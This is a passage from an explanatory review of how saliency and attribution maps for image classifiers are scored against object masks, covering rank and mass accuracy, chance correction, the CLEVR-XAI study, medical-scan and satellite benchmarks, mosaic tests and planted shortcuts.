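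Rank accuracy behaves differently because the mask also sets the cut-off. Suppose a map has *h* hits with a mask of K features, and the researcher adds *m* features to the mask. The top K becomes the top K + *m*. All the old hits are still hits, and there may be *g* new ones, so the score changes from *h*/K to (*h* + *g*)/(K + *m*). It falls whenever *g*/*m*, the number of new hits per added feature, is less than the old score.

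In the 4 by 4 map, the original mask gave 3 hits out of 4. Adding the bottom left and top right corners, which have relevances of 0 and 1, enlarges the mask to six pixels. The top six relevances are 20, 16, 14, 12, 11 and 10, and only the same three pixels fall inside the mask. Rank accuracy therefore drops from 0.75 to 0.50, while mass accuracy rises from 54/128 to 55/128. Adding only the pixel with a relevance of 14 to the original mask would have raised rank accuracy to 0.80.

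A larger mask is therefore a stricter test of the map, because weakly ranked features must also rank above the background. Arras and colleagues found both effects when they scored maps for the same questions with a mask of the target object and then with a mask of all the objects. The skill scores below are approximate because they use the average chance levels of 0.026 and 0.162.

| From target object to all objects | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Skill score for rank accuracy |
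|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 to 0.96 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 to 0.97 | 0.53 to 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 to 0.73 | 0.49 to 0.34 | 0.48 to 0.21 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.08 |

With the larger mask, mass accuracy rises in every row, as it must. SmoothGrad's rank accuracy falls by 0.15, even though the chance level rises by almost as much. Deconvnet's rank accuracy rises by only 0.02, which is less than the rise in the chance level. Only Integrated Gradients clearly improves after correcting for chance.

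### Averages and comparisons between datasets

Two methods that explain the same predictions and use the same masks have the same chance levels, so their average raw scores can be compared directly. The correction is needed when the masks differ.

The chance level of an average score is the average of K/N over the images. *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (2026) applies the same principle to image search, where the number of correct answers varies between searches. It computes the chance of success for each search and then averages those values.

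A paper can average the skill scores of individual images, or compute one skill score from the average raw score and average chance level, and the two methods may give different results. Suppose one image has a mask covering 5% of it and a score of 0.50, and another has a mask covering 80% and a score of 0.78. Their skill scores are 0.47 and −0.10, which average 0.19. The second method uses an average raw score of 0.64 and an average chance level of 0.425, which give a skill score of 0.37. The first method gives more weight to gains and losses on images with large masks, because it divides them by a smaller number. Either method is defensible, but a paper should state which one it uses.

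Mask sizes can vary a lot within one dataset. In the pet photographs, the mask covers 29.7% of the image on average, with a standard deviation of 16.4 percentage points, so an average raw score combines images with very different chance levels. Publishing K/N alongside each image's score would let readers correct for chance themselves.

Comparing scores across datasets requires adjusting for object position as well as mask size. If objects are centred in one dataset and scattered in another, the same skill score against a random ranking is less impressive in the first, because a centred blob would also do well there. The comparison is fairer if both skill scores use the centred blob as their baseline.

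## What did the first test, on synthetic scenes with known objects, find?

The study that introduced rank accuracy has three versions. The first, *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Osman, Arras and Samek, 2020), scored three explanation methods on computer-generated scenes. In February 2021 the same researchers replaced that preprint with a longer one, which has CLEVR-XAI in its title and covers eleven methods and harder questions. The journal *Information Fusion* published the final version, *CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022), in May 2022. The scores quoted here come from the preprints, so anyone citing them should check them against the journal's tables.

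### The scenes and the simple questions

The scenes imitate CLEVR, a dataset that Johnson and colleagues made in 2017 to test how well networks reason about pictures. Each of the 10,000 new pictures shows 3 to 10 solids on a grey surface. Each solid has one of three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials (metal or rubber), and solids often hide parts of one another.

A program writes the questions. It starts from a list of everything in the scene and applies a chain of operations. To ask for the shape of the large red thing, for example, it keeps the large objects, then the red ones among them, checks that exactly one remains, which is the target, and reads off its shape. Arras and colleagues generated four questions per picture, one each about shape, colour, size and material. After they discarded the ill-posed ones, 39,761 "simple" questions remained.

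They got the masks by rendering every scene a second time with the lights off and each object in its own flat colour, so a pixel's colour identifies its object. Each simple question has two masks, one of the target object alone and one of all the objects.

We can trust the target's mask here for two reasons besides the uninformative grey floor. Questions about the same picture have different targets, so a map that always highlights the most prominent object will fail on most of them. The colours of the other objects also shouldn't reveal the target's colour.

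The argument has a gap, though, because a network has to tell "the large ball" apart from everything else in the scene to find it. If the network rejects a similar object after comparing it with the target, a faithful map might put relevance on both. The relevance on the rejected object would then count as a mistake because it falls outside the mask.

### The network

Arras and colleagues explained the answers of a Relation Network, a design that Santoro and colleagues published in 2017. Four convolutional layers turn the picture into a 7 by 7 grid, and a separate part of the network turns the question into a list of 128 numbers. The network attaches this list to every pair of grid cells and runs each pair through another four layers, which are the same for all pairs. It then adds up the results, and three final layers choose one of 28 possible answers.

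They picked this design because it was about the simplest one that did well on CLEVR. After training on the original CLEVR questions, the model answered 93.3% of the CLEVR test questions and 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They scored the maps only for questions the model answered correctly.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the network used the right object. Questions about size and material have only two possible answers, so a network that relies on the wrong object will still be right about half the time. Osman and colleagues show a possible case, in which the network correctly classifies a half-hidden brown object as "small" but rank accuracy is 0.08 for LRP and 0.19 for Integrated Gradients. Such cases can't be common, because if lucky answers are about as frequent as wrong ones, they make up only around 2% of the total.

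### The scores on simple questions

These are the mean rank accuracies with the target object as the mask. A random ranking would get about 0.03 in the first column.

| | All correct answers | Very confident answers | Targets above 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
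| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| VarGrad | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Deconvnet | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

(Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the picture, where SmoothGrad takes their mean.)

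The top two rows are nearly the same method. Both pass relevance backwards only along positive contributions. An input's share of a neuron's relevance is

(its positive contribution) / (the sum of all positive contributions + the bias, if positive).

Suppose a neuron with no bias has a relevance of 8, and its three inputs contributed 6, 2 and −4. The rule leaves out the −4 and passes relevances of 6, 2 and 0 to the inputs. Excitation backprop uses this rule in every layer, and the LRP variant in the table uses it in every layer except the first, which has a different rule.

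Osman and colleagues had used the positive-only rule throughout, called it LRP and reported a score of 0.69. In the 2021 version, the same configuration is called "excitation backprop" and has the same score, while "LRP" refers to the variant that scores 0.72. The 0.03 difference between the top two rows therefore comes from changing the rule in one layer.

### Why object size matters so much

LRP scores 0.38 higher than the plain gradient over all questions, but only 0.18 higher when the target covers more than 1,000 pixels. Its lead over Guided Grad-CAM shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. Much of the ranking in the first column therefore reflects how well the methods pick out small objects.

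Grad-CAM is the extreme case. Its mean score is 0.17 but its median is only 0.01, so it missed the target almost completely on half of the questions. It scores 0.55 on large targets, and chance explains little of that rise because even the largest target covers only 12% of the picture.

Part of the trouble is that the cells of the 7 by 7 grid are larger than many of the targets. Stretching the grid over the whole picture also moves its outermost cells towards the edge. The convolutional layers use no padding, so these cells are centred about 15 pixels from the edge, but ordinary interpolation puts them about 9 pixels from it. This shift of 6 or 7 pixels is about half the width of an average small object.

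The network's design probably hurts Grad-CAM too. The convolutional layers process only the picture, and the question enters afterwards. Grad-CAM combines the 24 pattern grids of the last convolutional layer using one weight for each, so a new question can change the map only through those weights. The weights can emphasise metal things over rubber things, for example, but they can't directly emphasise one position over another. This would matter less in an ordinary image classifier, which has no question to answer.

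### Confidence

When the test was limited to answers the network gave a probability above 0.99999, the mean score for LRP rose from 0.72 to 0.76 and its standard deviation fell from 0.15 to 0.10. The mean score for gradient times input stayed at 0.31. The LRP result is some evidence that the masks correspond to what the network used, since the network's confidence should make no difference if they were unrelated.

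Object size isn't the whole reason scores rise on confident answers, even if the network is more confident about larger objects, which are also easier to score well on. In the 2020 version, which uses a slightly lower confidence threshold of 0.9999, restricting the test to targets of above-average size raised the score by 0.08 for Integrated Gradients and 0.03 for LRP. Restricting it to confident answers raised the score by 0.02 for Integrated Gradients and 0.04 for LRP. If size were the whole explanation, the two methods would have gained in the same proportions both times.

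### The baseline of Integrated Gradients

The rank accuracy of 0.53 for Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline image. Osman and colleagues got that score with a plain image in the average colour of the training pictures, which is close to the grey of the floor. With a black image, which the method's inventors used, they got 0.27, about the same as the 0.28 for gradient times input in that version.

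This helps because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. That difference is now close to zero wherever the picture shows bare floor, so those pixels get almost no relevance, regardless of how much they affected the network's output.

Choosing grey therefore builds in the assumption that the floor doesn't matter, which is legitimate in these scenes because it's true. This assumption probably accounts for much of the method's mass accuracy of 0.97 with the mask of all objects. It can't account for all of the 0.53 on single targets, since a map that highlighted every object equally would score only about 0.16.

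Gradient times input has the opposite problem, because the grey floor has a pixel value well above zero. Osman and colleagues didn't centre the pixel values before training. If they had centred them around the floor's grey, gradient times input would have had the same advantage and might have ranked much higher.

### Which region is right for a complex question?

The 2021 version adds 100,000 complex questions, whose programs have 11 steps on average and at most 24. One question asks for the material of the large object to the left of the big purple metallic ball. The answer is a property of the large object, but identifying that object requires finding the ball first, so it isn't obvious whether relevance on the ball should count as correct.

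Arras and colleagues didn't settle on one answer. Besides the mask of all objects, they built three others from the steps of the question's program:

- *Unique* contains every object that the program singles out along the way, here the ball and the large object.
- *Unique first-non-empty* also covers questions that single nothing out. It includes the first non-empty set of objects that turns up when one goes through the program's steps from last to first.
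- *Union* contains every object that any step returns, including those that later steps discard.

The unique mask is empty or undefined for about 10,000 of the questions. Arras and colleagues also left out counting questions, which the network answers less accurately, and "is there a ...?" questions with the answer "no", where no object in the scene matches. On the remaining questions, the mean rank accuracies were as follows.

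| Mask | Average number of objects | Average share of the picture | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | 2.0 | 5% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Unique first-non-empty | 2.5 | 6% | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Union | 4.8 | 12% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| All objects | 6.5 | 16% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

LRP scores higher than Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation whichever mask is used. Those two are level with the unique mask but 0.14 apart with the union mask, and correcting for chance doesn't remove this difference. From the unique mask to the union mask, the skill score of Integrated Gradients rises from about 0.46 to 0.60, while that of guided backpropagation falls slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44.

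The two methods look equally good under the unique mask, but Integrated Gradients looks clearly better under the union mask. The program can't show which mask is right, because it describes one way of answering the question and the network may have learned another. The choice of the right region was therefore partly the researchers' own, even though they knew every pixel of the scene.

### Three checks

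The masks leave out shadows, although a shadow can reveal an object's shape. If a network used the shadow, a faithful map would place relevance outside the mask. Shadows reveal much less about colour, so the scores on colour questions help show how much this matters. LRP scored 0.73 on colour questions, against 0.72 on all simple questions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.54 against 0.53, Guided backpropagation 0.56 against 0.53, and VarGrad 0.43 against 0.46. Shadows don't seem to have distorted the ranking of methods much.

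The mask of all objects gives a weaker check because it only tests whether a map's relevance stays off the empty floor. LRP and Integrated Gradients pass easily. The plain gradient has a mass accuracy of only 0.66 and Grad-CAM only 0.32, so much of their relevance lies on the floor, which carries no information. The order by rank accuracy changes slightly at the top, where excitation backprop (0.76) overtakes LRP (0.74).

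Osman and colleagues also ran a test that needs no mask. They replaced up to 200 of the most relevant pixels, one at a time, with the average colour and measured the drop in the network's accuracy. LRP did slightly better than Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input did poorly, the same order the masks gave. The agreement is valuable because this test directly measures the effect on the network. However, it covers only three methods, and painting pixels grey may favour maps that highlight objects, since a grey patch on a grey floor changes very little.

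### The conflict with earlier tests

Arras and colleagues report that their ranking contradicts three earlier studies.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, scrambled the weights of trained networks and also trained networks on scrambled labels. If a map explains a network, it should change when the network changes. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The results on CLEVR-XAI are the reverse, with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM doing well and the other two doing badly.

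Hooker and colleagues (2019) deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest, retrained the network on the damaged pictures and measured how much accuracy it lost. By this test, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random rankings. Sixt and colleagues (2020) argued that LRP, guided backpropagation and several related methods produce maps that don't depend on the network's later layers and so can't faithfully explain its predictions.

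Arras and colleagues answer that the first two tests are too far removed from the prediction the map is supposed to explain. Scrambling the weights or retraining produces a different network, whereas their own test leaves the model and the data unchanged. They suggest that the problem in the third test may become serious only in very deep networks, and theirs has 12 layers. They present these explanations as suspicions, and the scores don't confirm them.

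Some of the conflict arises because the scrambling test checks whether a map depends on the network, not whether it is precise. A Grad-CAM map can change when the weights change and still be too coarse to pick out a small ball.

Guided backpropagation's result is harder to reconcile with its earlier failure. The method's score of 0.53 on simple questions is far above the 0.16 or so that a map of all objects would get, so its maps must depend on the question, which reaches them only through the network. A map that merely traced edges couldn't do this. But this test never changes the network, so it can't show whether the maps would change if the network began to rely on something else. Scrambling the Relation Network's weights and scoring the maps again would help. If guided backpropagation's score stayed near 0.5, the critics would be right. If it fell to chance, the earlier failure would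 look specific to the networks that Adebayo and colleagues tested.

In one scene, the network gave the colour of a small, shiny purple block as "blue". The scene also contained a large blue cube. The plain gradient put 94% of its relevance on the purple block, and LRP put 37% there. Arras and colleagues think the network had used the blue cube. If so, the gradient map was the more misleading of the two and would have scored far higher. Wrong answers like this one don't count towards the scores, but the example shows that the methods can disagree about which object the network used, and that the map closer to the researcher's assumption then gets the higher score.

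### How far to trust the ranking

Arras and colleagues tuned the pooling rule on the same simple questions whose scores they report. They also used those questions to choose other settings, such as the LRP rules, the Integrated Gradients baseline and the layer for Grad-CAM.

This matters little, at least statistically. With 39,027 correct answers and a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of LRP's mean is below 0.001, so picking the luckiest of a few dozen variants would hardly change it. The chosen settings also produced largely the same order on the complex questions, without retuning.

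The greater problem is that the ranking compares methods at their best settings. A researcher with real photographs has no masks to tune on and has to guess the settings. For Integrated Gradients, choosing the wrong baseline lowers the score by 0.26, more than the gap between LRP and SmoothGrad.

Samek also helped to develop LRP, the method that won. In *benchmarking neural network explanations*, an article from his research institute, BIFOLD, he says he is "extremely happy" that LRP came out among the best. This is not evidence of bias, and the dataset and scoring code are public, but researchers who know a method well tend to find its best settings. The step from 0.69 to 0.72 between the two preprints is an example. As of May 2024, Arras, Osman and Samek still promised on the dataset's project page, *CLEVR-XAI*, to release the code that produced the heatmaps "with some delay". Outsiders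 could score their own maps, but to repeat the original comparison they would have had to rebuild the network and the explanation methods.

The highest attainable score is also unknown. Arras and colleagues leave open whether any method could reach 1.0, since the network may have low confidence in some answers and may use several objects at once. LRP's score of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that 28% of its map is wrong.

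The study's main limitation is that it used a single network, a small model with four convolutional layers that takes 128 by 128 pixel images. It didn't test vision transformers, which many current systems use. The 2021 ranking covers eleven methods, all from 2018 or earlier.

### A later use of the scenes

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, returned to CLEVR-XAI with a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers. This kind of classifier can't take a question as input, so Katakam changed the task to classifying whether metal or rubber objects dominate the scene, using the 4,952 examples in which at least 60% of the objects shared the queried material. The network reached 91.5% accuracy. The mask covered all the objects. The scores didn't include rank accuracy; the closest were intersection over union and mass accuracy.

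| | Pointing game | Intersection over union | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.158 | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| Gradient | 0.282 | 0.124 | 0.162 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.290 | 0.109 | 0.151 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.108 | 0.179 | 0.169 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.002 | 0.129 | 0.151 |
| Katakam's weighted gradient | 0.204 | 0.129 | 0.166 |

The new method, which weights each gradient by how large the gradients at that pixel were during training, beats Integrated Gradients by 18% on intersection over union. Katakam emphasises this result, but a random map beats Integrated Gradients by slightly more. On mass accuracy, every method scores within 0.015 of random.

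Integrated Gradients put 97% of its relevance on the objects in the original study but 15% here, where the objects cover 16% of the picture. The black baseline that Katakam used must explain part of the drop, but it can't explain all of it, because the plain gradient has no baseline and also fell, from 0.66 to 0.16. The 0.66 came from squared gradients, which accounts for some of that difference. Altering the most relevant pixels didn't distinguish the gradient from a random map either. The network may have used cues from all over the picture, or its gradients may have been mostly noise.

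Katakam's pictures were 64 by 64 pixels, which left Grad-CAM with a grid of 2 by 2 cells, and its most relevant pixel almost never fell on an object. This agrees with the original finding that Grad-CAM does badly when its cells are larger than the objects. The experiment neither confirms nor overturns the 2021 ranking of the other methods, because the task, network, baseline and scores all changed at once.

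## On photographs and medical scans, what does a low score mean?

The program that drew Arras and colleagues' scenes also produced the masks. For photographs and scans, people have to draw the masks, and they usually do so for another purpose, such as training software to outline animals or measure infected lung tissue.

These masks make rank accuracy attractive. Many already exist. The Oxford-IIIT Pet collection, for example, has them for 7,349 of its 7,390 photographs. A map and a mask of the same picture line up pixel by pixel, so nobody has to match their features by hand. When a map misses, a person can lay it over the picture and see where the relevance fell, as Zhang and colleagues did with their sink and faucet. However, Cedro and Chlebus point out that large image collections rarely include masks, so these tests are limited to the collections that do.

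### Four causes of a low score

If a map scores low even after a correction for chance, the most obvious explanation is that the network relies on the marked region but the explanation method doesn't show it. Sometimes the method is too coarse, as Grad-CAM was for the small objects in CLEVR-XAI. On a standard ResNet with images of 224 by 224 pixels, each Grad-CAM grid cell covers 1,024 pixels. The average mask in one set of collapsed-lung X-rays that Cedro and Chlebus used has only 709 pixels.

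The model may instead rely on something outside the mask. It may have learned a shortcut, or it may use a background feature (a suppressor variable) to cancel noise in the object. A faithful map then scores low, as in the example of the duck and the water.

The mask can also be wrong or too coarse. If an annotator draws a box around a round ball, the ball fills 79% of the box, so a map that ranks exactly the ball's pixels first scores only about 0.80. Experts can also disagree about where to draw an outline. If two radiologists each mark 1,000 pixels of a scan and agree on 700, a map that matches one outline perfectly scores 0.70 against the other. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that future tests use scans marked by several experts, with masks that reflect how far the experts agree.

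Finally, the model may need only part of the object, like the hen's head. If a cat covers 29.7% of a photograph and its face is a fifth of that area, a map with all its relevance on the face scores about 0.40 with ties broken at random, not far above the chance level of 0.30.

More than one of these causes can affect the same picture, and the score alone can't separate them.

### A classifier that reads the hospital's marker

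In a hypothetical case, two hospitals supply chest X-rays for training a pneumonia classifier. One treats most of the pneumonia patients, and its machine prints a small letter in the corner of every scan. The classifier learns to use the letter and does very well on new scans from the same two hospitals.

In one scan, a radiologist outlines the infected tissue, which covers 2,000 of the 50,176 pixels. The model relies only on the letter, which covers 400 pixels outside the outline. One explanation method puts all its relevance on the letter, so its map is exactly right. The score is the fraction of the 2,000 top-ranked pixels that fall inside the outline. The first 400 are the letter's pixels, so they all miss. The other 1,600 are picked at random from the remaining pixels, which all tie at zero relevance, and about 64 of them fall inside the outline. The score is therefore 64/2,000, or about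 0.03.

Another method highlights dense tissue in any chest X-ray, whatever the classifier does. Of its top 2,000 pixels, 1,600 lie in the infected area, so it scores 0.80. A researcher who chose between the methods by score would keep the wrong one. She would also conclude that the classifier relies on the lungs, and might approve it for a third hospital whose scans have no letter.

Akhtar objects to localisation scores in general because a method that favours the foreground will score well regardless of how the model behaves. The problem also affects tests on models without shortcuts. If a network does rely on the lungs, the biased method's high score on those scans is deserved only by luck, because the method would produce the same map for a network that ignored the lungs. A test that uses only networks that rely on the right region therefore can't expose the bias.

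The failure is also harder to spot when the mask is large. If the infected area covered 9,000 pixels, the map of the letter would score 0.17, just below the chance level of 0.18. That looks like the score of a mediocre map, although every pixel with any relevance is outside the mask.

### Eleven classifiers and three sets of masks

In May 2026, Cedro and Chlebus reported a large test of whether bigger models have better explanations. They compared eleven image classifiers, from a DenseNet with 6.9 million parameters to a vision transformer with 303 million. They trained seven from scratch and fine-tuned four that other researchers had already trained on large image collections. Each classifier sorted greyscale images into two classes. They trained each one three times with different random seeds.

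They then explained 200 random test pictures per seed with five methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP and feature permutation. GradientSHAP is a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over random baselines and noisy copies of the picture. Feature permutation swaps 16 by 16 pixel patches between pictures and measures the effect on the output.

The table gives their results. The averages for each method and the skill scores are calculated from their published figures, with the average mask share as the chance level.

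| | COVID-19 X-rays | Pet photographs | Collapsed-lung X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mask share | 18.1% | 29.7% | 1.4% |
| Classifier's AUC | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.77 to 0.87 |
| Rank accuracy, lowest to highest | 0.195 to 0.377 | 0.293 to 0.458 | 0.009 to 0.033 |
| Skill score, lowest to highest | 0.02 to 0.24 | −0.01 to 0.23 | −0.01 to 0.02 |
| Average for feature permutation | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.015 |
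| Average for Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.016 |
| Average for GradientSHAP | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.024 |
| Average for Integrated Gradients | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.026 |
| Average for the plain gradient | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.023 |

(The AUC is the area under the ROC curve. Here it compares the classifier's scores for positive and negative pictures, not the relevance of pixels.)

Cedro and Chlebus don't correct rank accuracy for chance in their main text. The pet photographs have the highest raw scores, as they report, but the best skill scores on the pets and the COVID-19 scans are almost equal. On the collapsed-lung scans, hardly any results are far from a random ranking.

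Even the COVID-19 scores are less impressive than their skill scores suggest, because infections occur in the lungs. If the lungs filled 40% of an X-ray, a map that ranked the lung pixels first, in random order, would average about 0.181/0.40 = 0.45 on the COVID-19 scans and 0.035 on the collapsed lungs. None of the 55 combinations of model and method reached either figure. The true lung area may differ from 40%, but a baseline like this would have been useful in the study.

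The scores for collapsed lungs are uncertain for another reason. Only 2,669 of the 12,047 scans have a mask, and Cedro and Chlebus don't explain in the main text how they scored the rest. If they scored the scans without masks as zero, the chance level would be about 0.003 and the best score would be ten times chance.

The results for their second metric, Dual-Polarity Precision, suggest that they left these scans out. This metric averages the share of positive relevance inside the mask and the share of negative relevance outside it. Grad-CAM has no negative relevance, so its value is half the share of relevance inside the mask. Doubling it gives shares of 0.19 to 0.30 on the COVID-19 scans, 0.31 to 0.45 on the pets and 0.014 to 0.020 on the collapsed lungs. In all three collections, the lowest share is about equal to the average mask share, which would be unlikely if most of the collapsed-lung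 results were zeros.

The same arithmetic shows that 0 is too low a baseline for methods without negative relevance. A completely flat map would score half the mask share, or about 0.15, close to the two vision transformers' 0.155 and 0.158. Cedro and Chlebus set the baseline at 0 for these methods and note that Grad-CAM is clearly above it on the pets.

### Which causes can the study separate?

The design is best at detecting poor maps, because it applies five methods to the same model and the same masks. On the COVID-19 scans, the smaller vision transformer scored 0.293 with the plain gradient and 0.195 with Grad-CAM, a difference that must come from the methods. Cedro and Chlebus also shuffled the pixels of pet photographs and found that Grad-CAM's maps for the two transformers barely changed. This is only weak evidence that Grad-CAM suits these models poorly, because the measured distance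 depends on the scale of each map.

The scores also make it unlikely that the classifiers used only part of each collapsed lung. If a faithful map put all its relevance on a quarter of the mask, its rank accuracy would be at least 0.25. To score 0.033, the highest average in the collection, a model would have to use about 2% of the mask, or 14 pixels.

The remaining explanations for the low scores are harder to tell apart. Cedro and Chlebus think the results are consistent with classifiers that rely on confounding features or imaging artefacts. This is plausible, since doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, for example, and a classifier could learn to recognise the drain. But poor maps would produce the same scores, and so would outlines that miss the visible signs of a collapse. Cedro and Chlebus did not cover the marked region, or everything else, to see which the classifier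 needs. They checked whether the maps depend on the network's weights, but only on the pet photographs.

Cedro and Chlebus also chose test pictures at random and don't mention keeping only those classified correctly. When a classifier misses a collapsed lung, we have little reason to expect the attribution map to assign relevance to it. With an AUC of 0.77 to 0.87, many such errors are possible.

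They argue that results like these support using explanation scores to audit medical classifiers. Such an audit would be useful for flagging classifiers that need further testing. A classifier with an AUC of 0.87 whose maps score no better than chance would need it, whichever cause is responsible.

### Do larger models score better?

Cedro and Chlebus compared models of different sizes within each family: four ResNets, three DenseNets and two vision transformers. Testing each family on three collections, with five methods and two metrics, made 90 tests. They found no significant difference in 48. The largest model came first in 11, and smaller models matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were small, even the significant ones.

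The safest reading of the count of 11 is that size had no consistent effect, not that it does harm. If size made no difference, the largest model would come first about a quarter of the time among four models, a third among three and half between two. It came first in 26% of the significant tests, a little below the average of those rates.

Previous training had no consistent effect either. Pretrained models did significantly better in 15 comparisons, and models trained from scratch did as well or better in another 15. Pretraining did make a clear difference to Grad-CAM's score for a ResNet-50 on the pets, which was 0.458 with pretraining on ImageNet and 0.373 without.

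Most of the scores behind these results are close to chance, especially on the collapsed lungs, which make up a third of the tests. An effect of model size would be hard to see there even if it existed. Cedro and Chlebus also define "explanation quality" narrowly, as agreement with the mask. A larger model might rely more on the object but have noisier gradients, and the two changes could cancel out in the score.

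### Satellite pictures with no background

Klotz and colleagues included a random map in their 2025 test, which makes their rank accuracies easier to interpret. They used three collections of satellite pictures in which every pixel belongs to a land type, such as forest or farmland. A network had to name all the types in a picture, and each type had its own mask. They scored five explanation methods on 1,024 test pictures from each collection. The methods were Grad-CAM, LRP, occlusion (which moves a blank patch across the picture), LIME (which fits a simple model to versions of the picture with some segments blanked out) and DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activity with its activity on a baseline picture).

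| Rank accuracy | BigEarthNet (Europe) | DeepGlobe (South and South-East Asia) | Five Billion Pixels (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Lowest of the five methods | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Highest of the five methods | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The best methods score only 0.06 to 0.11 above a random map. The gains are smallest on BigEarthNet, whose masks come from an existing land-cover product, while people annotated the other two collections by hand. Less accurate masks could explain the smaller gains, but so could the coarser pictures or the different network.

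The random baseline on DeepGlobe is puzzling because it scored 0.37 on rank accuracy and 0.59 on Top-K intersection. A random map should have the same average on both, equal to the share of the picture that the mask covers. The gap is too large to be luck over 1,024 pictures if both scores used the same masks and the standard definitions. Klotz and colleagues don't comment on it. DeepGlobe has 1.71 types of land per picture on average, so the average mask would cover about 0.58 of the picture, which makes the rank accuracy score the more suspicious of the two.

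Klotz and colleagues also tested the reliability of ten explanation metrics by adding noise to the pictures or to the network's weights. If the predicted class stayed the same, a reliable metric should have given similar scores and kept the methods in the same order. If the class changed, the scores should have got worse. On a combined reliability scale from 0 to 1, rank accuracy got 0.52, and only Top-K intersection did worse, at 0.51. The best metric, which measures how stable a map is under small changes to the input, got 0.79.

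Rank accuracy passed the tests with harmless noise but did badly when the noise changed the prediction. Klotz and colleagues attribute the poor result to pictures filled by a single type of land, where the score is always 1 and noise can't lower it. This is a real weakness on such pictures, but the test may be too strict in other cases, because a network that mistakes a field for a meadow may still be relying on the field.

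They also warn about the masks. Land changes, so an old reference map may mark a forest that no longer exists. Some labels also occur together, such as ships and sea, so a network may use the water as a shortcut to identify ships.

A network also probably needs only part of the mask when the region is large and uniform. In one picture, Klotz and colleagues blacked out a patch of farmland, and the network's confidence that the picture showed agricultural land rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The black patch was unlike anything in the training data, which may account for the rise. But the remaining farmland was evidently enough, and no particular part of it had to be at the top of the ranking.

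They recommend using localisation scores only with accurate pixel-level masks, and preferably with a metric that allows for the size of the region.

### Image mosaics

A mosaic test needs no hand-drawn masks. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, two of a target class and two of other classes. They used each method to explain the target class and measured the share of positive relevance that fell on the two target photographs. This score, taken from earlier work by Arias-Duart and colleagues, is mass accuracy with half the mosaic as the mask, so a random map gets 0.5.

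The mosaic addresses the objection about foreground bias, because a method that highlights any prominent object will highlight all four photographs and score about 0.5. The score also doesn't drop when the network uses only part of the object, since relevance on a cat's face lies inside the cat photograph.

Rank accuracy would lose this second advantage, because a map must cover the whole mask to get a perfect score. A faithful map with all its relevance on a tenth of the target area would score 0.53, so mosaics work much better with mass accuracy than with rank accuracy.

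Fresz and colleagues tested eight methods on VGG11 and ResNet-50 networks. They began with mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, which the networks should easily tell apart, and mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog. The scores were much lower for the dogs. When a network can't distinguish the breeds, even a faithful map need not favour the right photographs, so a low score may reflect the model rather than the map. The researchers therefore recommend reading the scores together with the model's accuracy.

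Accuracy can show that a network confuses two breeds, but not that it relies on a shortcut that works. The mosaic can't show this either if the shortcut is inside the photograph. For example, if every photograph of a duck contains water, relevance on the water counts as correct. Fresz and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that a map with relevance on a single pixel can get a perfect score without being useful.

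They also checked whether the methods failed on the same mosaics. On the mountain dogs, the scores of some methods, including Grad-CAM and SHAP, rose and fell almost together. The scores were less closely related on the easier mosaics. Shared failures suggest a cause in the network or the picture, since separate faults in the maps would be less likely to coincide. The low scores of all five methods on collapsed lungs fit this pattern, but three use gradients at the input and the other two produce coarse maps, so weaknesses shared between methods could also explain the low scores.

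The networks in this test were trained on single photographs and could use the whole mosaic at once. Fresz and colleagues describe a stricter design by Rao and colleagues, which gives the network a separate output stage for each photograph in the grid. Information from the other photographs can't reach that stage, so any relevance assigned to them is certainly an error in the explanation method. However, the researcher has to alter the network, and the result applies to the altered version.

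### Planted shortcuts

A researcher can also deliberately create a shortcut and use it as the mask. In the invented pneumonia example, she could print a letter on every training scan that shows pneumonia and on no others. After training, she would erase the letter from some scans, add it to healthy ones and count how many predictions changed. If nearly all of them did, the network would be relying on the letter, which would make it the right region to score against. A faithful map should then score high when the mask is the letter, and at or below chance when the mask is the infected tissue.

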